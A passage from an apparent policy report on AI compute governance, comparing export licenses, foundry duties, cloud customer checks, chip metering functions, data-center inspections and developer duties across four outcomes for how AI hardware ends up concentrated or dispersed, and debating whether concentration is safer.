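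The rule is narrow as a safety measure because it depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on whether its model is dangerous. A broader rule could require cloud companies to identify every large customer and report very large jobs. The US came close to this in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the precision. It also required American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

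Cloud companies already have much of the information safety rules would need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 oversight mechanisms and judges that billing records, which show the chips and hours each customer used, are ready now. Customer identity checks would need some work, mainly on coordination between providers. In cooperative settings, software can identify AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, without looking at the customer's data. Nobody has systematically tested whether it would do as well with an uncooperative customer.

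### Functions built into chips

Chips could report some facts about themselves. To check a chip's location, a server could send it a message to sign with a key that only that chip holds, then time the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. The check is reliable only if that key stays secret.

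Metering would go further by counting a chip's operations, or by stopping the chip once it had used its allowance. Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted counters | Uses the performance counters that H100s already contain | Engineers built them for debugging, so they are not secure |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a tamper-proof case monitors the AI chip | It might slow the chip, and nobody has published how much |
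| Embedded blocks | Thousands of tiny circuits each check for a valid license | The blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single protected boundary |

Ten thousand embedded blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

None of these designs is ready. Ansari classifies metering as still needing research and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such functions, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If work started now, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

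Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought developers could probably design and test one kind of secure companion processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. A working retrofit would avoid most of the wait for new hardware, but nobody had publicly demonstrated one by the time of Ansari's survey.

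Specialization might make chips easier to regulate. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can only do inference, or only certain AI tasks. Taalas's single-model chip is close to an extreme case, because it is of little use for training a new model. Governments that wanted to limit training but allow people to use existing models could treat such chips more leniently than GPUs.

### Inspecting large data centers

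Inspectors could start without new technology if a government or company let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure the declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is narrow.

Checking what the chips do is harder. The site could log its jobs, and inspectors could repeat a sample of them in a facility that both sides trusted. They would then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a banned training run. Suppose an agreement banned runs above 10^26 operations. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% of that rate the smallest banned run would need about 70 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 144 million chip-hours in 60 days, so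 inspectors would have to account for more than half of that time to show that no such run took place.

Another proposal is to restrict the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and much slower links to the outside, fast enough to send text answers but too slow to exchange training updates. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

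No international agreement on AI provides for such inspections. Ansari describes the proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. Governments and researchers can still learn something without access. For example, Epoch AI used satellite images to make an estimate for Huawei's site in Horinger, though the range was wide and the images could not show what the chips were computing.

### Duties on frontier developers

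Governments can also regulate the companies that make the models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whichever chips the developer used and whoever owned them.

The threshold does not rise automatically as frontier training runs grow. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold compute, while training Covenant-72B, the open network's model, took about a twentieth of it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. Raising it would keep the duties on the most capable models but exempt some models the law now covers.

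In the US, developers' duty to report under Executive Order 14110 ended when the order was revoked, while the UK relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release. According to Ansari, neither government has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that companies report.

### The control points under four outcomes

The table compares these control points under four outcomes. The ratings are judgments about what each control point could do for safety if governments used it fully, not about what current law requires. A split between American and Chinese supply chains could occur alongside any of the other three outcomes.

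| Control point | Concentrated on merchant GPUs | Concentrated on in-house chips | Dispersed across many owners | Split between US and Chinese supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licenses | Strong, with one dominant seller | Partial, mainly for chips sent abroad | Partial, with many buyers to vet | No hold on chips made in China |
| Foundry duties | Strong | Strong, but current reports omit the largest programs | Strong, since the factories are the same | Each government reaches its own foundries |
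| Cloud customer checks | Strong | Covers renters but not the owner's own work | Weak where users own their chips | Covers Chinese companies renting American chips |
| Functions in chips | Strong once ready, through Nvidia | Each designer has to add them | Useful, since they travel with the chip | Each side must trust the other's chips |
| Inspections | Practical, with few large sites | Practical, with few large sites | Hard if sites are small | Possible if both governments agree |
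| Developer duties | Strong | Strong | Weak if no single developer is responsible | Each government regulates its own developers |

In-house chips reduce the value of rules on chip sales. When a TPU goes from a factory in Taiwan to Google's data center in Ohio, there is no outside buyer for officials to vet. Sending it to a Google data center abroad can require a license, but the exemption for American companies removes that requirement in the five countries the November rule added. Foundry and cloud rules matter more when in-house chips dominate. But cloud checks cover only customers, so they could reach Anthropic when it rents TPUs but not Google when it trains Gemini on its own TPUs. To cover Google's own training, governments would need to impose duties on developers or require foundry reports that include approved designers.

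A safety feature that Nvidia built into its GPUs would not reach Google's TPUs, which were already about 28% of the two companies' combined new capacity in the latest quarter. If in-house chips dominated, the feature would miss most new capacity. Regulators would still have to persuade only a few companies, though. Broadcom and Marvell help design the chips for all five American in-house programs, so rules for Nvidia and these two companies could reach almost every new American AI chip.

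Existing chips would stay in use for years without the new function. The share of all compute that they represent could still shrink quickly. If the world's stock grows by a factor of g each year, every new chip has the function, and nobody retires the old ones, the share without it after t years is 1/g^t:

| Yearly growth of the stock | Without the function after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
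|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold, the recent rate | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |

The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are enough for hundreds of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Rules based on new chips would therefore do more to limit the largest future runs than to prevent runs of a size that is already common.

The effect of dispersal depends heavily on the size of the sites. Fifty companies with large data centers would mean more inspections and more customers to vet, but every control point in the table would still work. Thousands of small sites would be much harder to supervise. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers with as few as 5,000 chips might need monitoring, because several of them could train a large model together. If every site had only 5,000 H100s, the compute sold by the end of 2025 would fill 4,000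 sites.

If an open network of volunteers trained a large model, there might be no obvious company for the EU's duty to apply to. Once people have copies of a trained model, control points on compute can only limit how many copies they run or how much further they train it. The November rule also removed an export control category for AI model weights, which the previous administration had created but never enforced.

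A split between American and Chinese supply chains would weaken American export controls, since Huawei can have its chips made at the Chinese foundry SMIC. But it would leave only two governments in control of most advanced AI hardware, which could make an agreement simpler to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart wrote their proposals with a US–China agreement in mind. Each side would probably distrust monitoring functions in chips the other had designed, so inspections would be more useful than within one country.

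The rules can also change the odds of these outcomes. Exempting American companies from the new license requirement in five countries makes it easier for the hyperscalers than for local companies to build there. Restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies give them more reason to buy from Huawei. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of regulating compute.

### Whether concentration is safer

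The safety case for concentration is mostly practical. Governments can inspect a few large sites and regulate a few developers more thoroughly than thousands of small ones. If a developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, a cloud company can still cut off access, which is impossible once people have their own copies of it. Scher and Thiergart add that centralizing compute reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate on monitoring.

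Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. A few companies with the most capable AI could gain great economic and political influence, including over the rules meant to restrain them. Regulators already depend on those companies for figures on training compute. BIS's list of approved designers started with the largest chip companies, while newcomers have to apply. An error at one dominant developer would affect more people than the same error at one of many.

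Supporters of compute governance reply that good rules can limit these dangers. Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, protecting privacy, and using compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. They also want regular reviews of which technologies the controls cover, and legal safeguards against misuse. These limits would protect researchers and small companies but would do less to limit the power of the largest developers. OpenAI employed three of the paper's eight lead authors, so the paper is not fully independent evidence on how far to trust such companies.

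Concentrating compute does not prevent every kind of misuse. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialized models could be dangerous even though they need little compute, and monitoring large clusters would not stop anyone from making them. Concentration also mostly delays the spread of general capabilities rather than preventing it. The delay is about three years for a developer with one-hundredth of the leader's budget. That time is still valuable if governments use it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a more capable model could exploit.

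*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proposes an alternative to company or government control, in which communities manage shared AI resources under rules that their members help write. The paper draws on Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that users had long managed together. It cites public computing programs such as the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as early examples for compute. Such programs could give more people a say over AI without scattering the chips across thousands of small sites. But the paper identifies the cost of compute and free-riding as obstacles, and none of these programs is close to a hyperscaler in scale.

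Most of the oversight that supporters of concentrated use want is possible without it. Foundry rules depend on how many companies make chips, and inspections depend on how many sites there are. If many independent companies ran large, registered data centers, both would still work, and no company would have as much power as the leaders have now. But safety would suffer, because more companies could train dangerous models and regulators would have to catch the least careful of them.

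That arrangement would also depend on chip manufacturing staying concentrated. Ansari warns that the period in which governments can use this concentration to put oversight functions into chips may last only about as long as it would take to develop those functions. China's separate supply chain has already put some AI hardware beyond the reach of American foundry rules.
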